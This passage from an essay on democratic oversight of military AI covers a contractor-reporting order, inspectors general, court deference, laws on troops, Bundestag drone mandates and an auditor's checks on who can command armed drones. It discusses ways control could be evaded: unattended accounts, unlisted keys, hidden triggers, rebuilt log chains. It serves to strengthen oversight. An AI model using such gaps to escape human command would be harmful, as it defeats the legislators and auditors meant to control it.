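The order has a defensible purpose. A president may need to discuss a secret weapon frankly with the company that builds it, and a hostile committee could demand details of those discussions to embarrass him. According to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, the order warns that officials would otherwise be "chilled" from sharing sensitive information with contractors. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, nonetheless called it "clearly unconstitutional". She also pointed out that whistleblower law would not protect a company that lost its contracts for answering Congress.

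The order does not override a congressional subpoena, according to law firms cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. But it sets no deadline for the White House to decide what a company must withhold. If a committee asked a contractor for every change to a targeting program since January, the contractor would tell the White House and wait. A list of software versions is hardly confidential advice to a president, so executive privilege should not cover it. The company may still prefer to wait for instructions, since a wrong guess could cost it billions of dollars. The lawyers were also unsure whether the order covers requests from the Government Accountability Office, which Congress could otherwise use to get around it.

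The timing was probably deliberate. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will control the committees from 3 January 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Reed, who helped write the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith is in line to chair its House equivalent. Chairs set hearings and can usually issue or arrange subpoenas, which minority members cannot do alone.

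Democrats' new majorities in Congress will find it easier to investigate than to legislate, because Trump can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats had won at least 255 House seats by 12 November and, with allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate, so they would need up to 35 Republicans in the House and up to 12 in the Senate.

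One of the first tests of congressional oversight may concern the unexplained Starshield slowdown in Ukraine. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump signs an executive order to restrict contractor response to Congress*, which relays reports by CNN and The Washington Post, says lawmakers have warned that they will withhold money for SpaceX as part of an investigation. It adds that the White House counsel has told agencies to get approval before any of their staff agree to testify. If both the company and the officials stay silent, withholding money may be the only way Congress can still apply pressure. But the armed forces use SpaceX's satellites too, and dependence on a single supplier can weaken Congress's leverage, because withholding money could damage the service it wants to investigate.

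### Testers and inspectors

Inspectors inside the Pentagon have access to software that Congress never sees. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. The Senate committee would give it much of the responsibility for testing autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If autonomous weapons doubled its workload, the office would have a sixth as much to spend on each system as it does now. It could reuse tests that contractors had already run, but it would then depend on the companies it is supposed to check.

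The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse, but has limited independence. A president can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress notice and reasons. The defence secretary can stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, though Congress must be told. A plot to misuse drones would almost certainly involve operational plans, so the secretary could use this power to block an audit of it.

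What an inspector is told to examine matters as much as his independence. The Senate committee's bill would order a year-long audit of the network accounts of reservists, who often lose access between training periods. Their accounts, including those on classified networks, would have to stay active through at least 180 days without use. The inspector general would then check whether reservists had less trouble logging in. This would solve a nuisance, but it would also leave many unattended accounts that a plotter could use, and the inspector general's list of questions does not include whether anyone did.

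### Judges, and laws about soldiers

A court can force a government to produce evidence that it has refused to give a legislature. Much of what the public knows about control over Claude Gov came out because Anthropic sued. But a court cannot begin an inquiry until somebody shows that the government harmed them, which is hard when the programme is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not prove that anyone was listening to them. A politician who suspects that military software is tracking him would face the same obstacle.

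Judges also tend to defer to the executive on security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash wanted to see the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, though no judge had read it. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. If a drone fired on a crowd, the executive could make the same claim of secrecy to investigators, and a judge who read the files might not understand them without an independent expert. The two Anthropic rulings show that deference varies from one court to another, so a plaintiff cannot predict whether a judge will defer.

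American laws on the domestic use of troops can be hard to apply to machines because they were written with soldiers in mind. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use "any part of" the army to enforce the law without express permission from the constitution or Congress, and an army drone is fairly clearly part of the army. A second law forbids officials to keep "troops or armed men" at a polling place. Given the law's purpose, a court might well decide that an armed drone hovering outside counts as troops, but a defence lawyer could argue otherwise. A third law requires the Pentagon to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the forces in searches and arrests. If a drone finds a protester and follows him home, and the police then arrest him, it is not obvious that any member of the forces took part.

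Congress could close these gaps with a sentence saying that a machine under military control counts as a soldier. Machines that belong to someone else would be harder to deal with, because the 1878 act restricts only the military and a president could borrow armed drones from a contractor or a police agency.

### Whether drones need a vote in Germany

Some legislatures can block a military deployment before it begins. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, before it sends armed forces into action abroad. A 2005 law requires the government's request to state the mission's purpose, area, duration and cost, the kinds of forces involved and the maximum number of soldiers. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later.

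The 2005 law applies when *soldiers* are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be. A German pilot at a base in Germany who fires a missile from a drone over Africa is a soldier involved in one, so the government would almost certainly need a Bundestag vote. The court has read the rule broadly before. In 2008 it decided that the Bundestag should have voted on sending German crew members to fly in NATO radar planes over Turkey in 2003. The planes carried no weapons, but they might have guided others into combat.

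An autonomous drone also has soldiers who launch and maintain it, and on the court's broad reading their involvement should be enough to require a Bundestag vote. This is less certain if a company's employees do the work under contract. The court could still require a vote based on the rule's purpose, since its 1994 ruling was about parliament's control of armed force and not only about protecting soldiers' lives. The Bundestag would do better to settle the question in advance by changing the law.

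A vote that limits only the number of soldiers may also authorise much more force than members expect. A mandate for 300 soldiers might once have meant 300 rifles. If each soldier supervised one drone, it would mean 300 drones, and that could rise to 6,000 without a new vote if each supervised 20. Members could reject any request that did not also limit the number of armed machines and define what they could do without human approval.

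Speed also weakens the Bundestag's vote. In an emergency, the German government may act first and seek approval afterwards. In a 2015 case about the evacuation of civilians from Libya, the constitutional court held that the government need not seek approval for an operation that has already ended, though it must inform the Bundestag promptly. A drone strike could be over in an hour, so one launched in an emergency might never come to a vote.

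A 1973 US law requires presidents to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011, the Obama administration continued air and drone strikes in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because it exposed Americans to little danger. A rule that depends on danger to soldiers will apply less often as machines replace them. The German rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on involvement in armed action.

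Germany's constitution lets either house of parliament end the use of troops against armed rebels at home. South Korea's National Assembly had a similar power over martial law in 2024, and it worked because enough members reached the chamber to vote. Neither power includes a procedure for making machines comply with the vote. A parliament would need to know in advance who could recall drones and whether that person's order would override the prime minister's.

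### What an auditor would ask for

Suppose a legislature sends an auditor to find out who can actually command a unit of 200 armed drones. An organisation chart would show only who is supposed to command them, so she would need four other things.

The auditor first needs a list of key-holders. It should include every person who can sign an order or an update, change permissions, use an emergency exception or edit the list itself, along with the contractor's staff and any foreign suppliers. She should then compare the list with the keys that the drones accept. Software can read the keys in seconds, so she can check every drone rather than a sample. If ten of the 200 drones contained an unlisted key, a random check of 20 would miss all ten about a third of the time, and a check of 60 would miss them less than 3 percent of the time.

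The auditor would also need the update history, with the date, digital fingerprint and signatures of each version. Engineers can make tampering detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting or changing an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator could still rebuild the whole chain, so the auditor's office should receive the newest fingerprint every day and keep it where the unit cannot alter it.

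Order logs show who used these powers, but they omit any order that nobody recorded, so an auditor should not begin with them. She could instead pick 50 flights from the battery and ammunition records and look for the order behind each. A missile that left the store on a day with no recorded order needs an explanation. Technicians who charge batteries have no reason to falsify their records if they don't know about a plot.

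Finally, she would need an independent copy of the whole system, including its weights and a few real drones, running on computers that neither the contractor nor the unit controls. Its fingerprints should match those of the drones in service, to confirm that she is testing the same system. She could then send it orders from people not on the list, from a commander whose authority has expired, and from the contractor's maintenance account. These tests could not rule out a hidden trigger, but they could find the forgotten passwords and leftover test accounts that a plotter is more likely to use.

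The contractor may withhold the weights from an auditor as a trade secret, the service may classify the logs, and the leader's office may claim privilege over the orders. A legislature can prevent much of this by writing the auditor's access into the purchase contract, before the forces depend on the drones. It should also let her test the unit without warning by removing an official from the list of key-holders and timing how long the drones continue to accept his orders.
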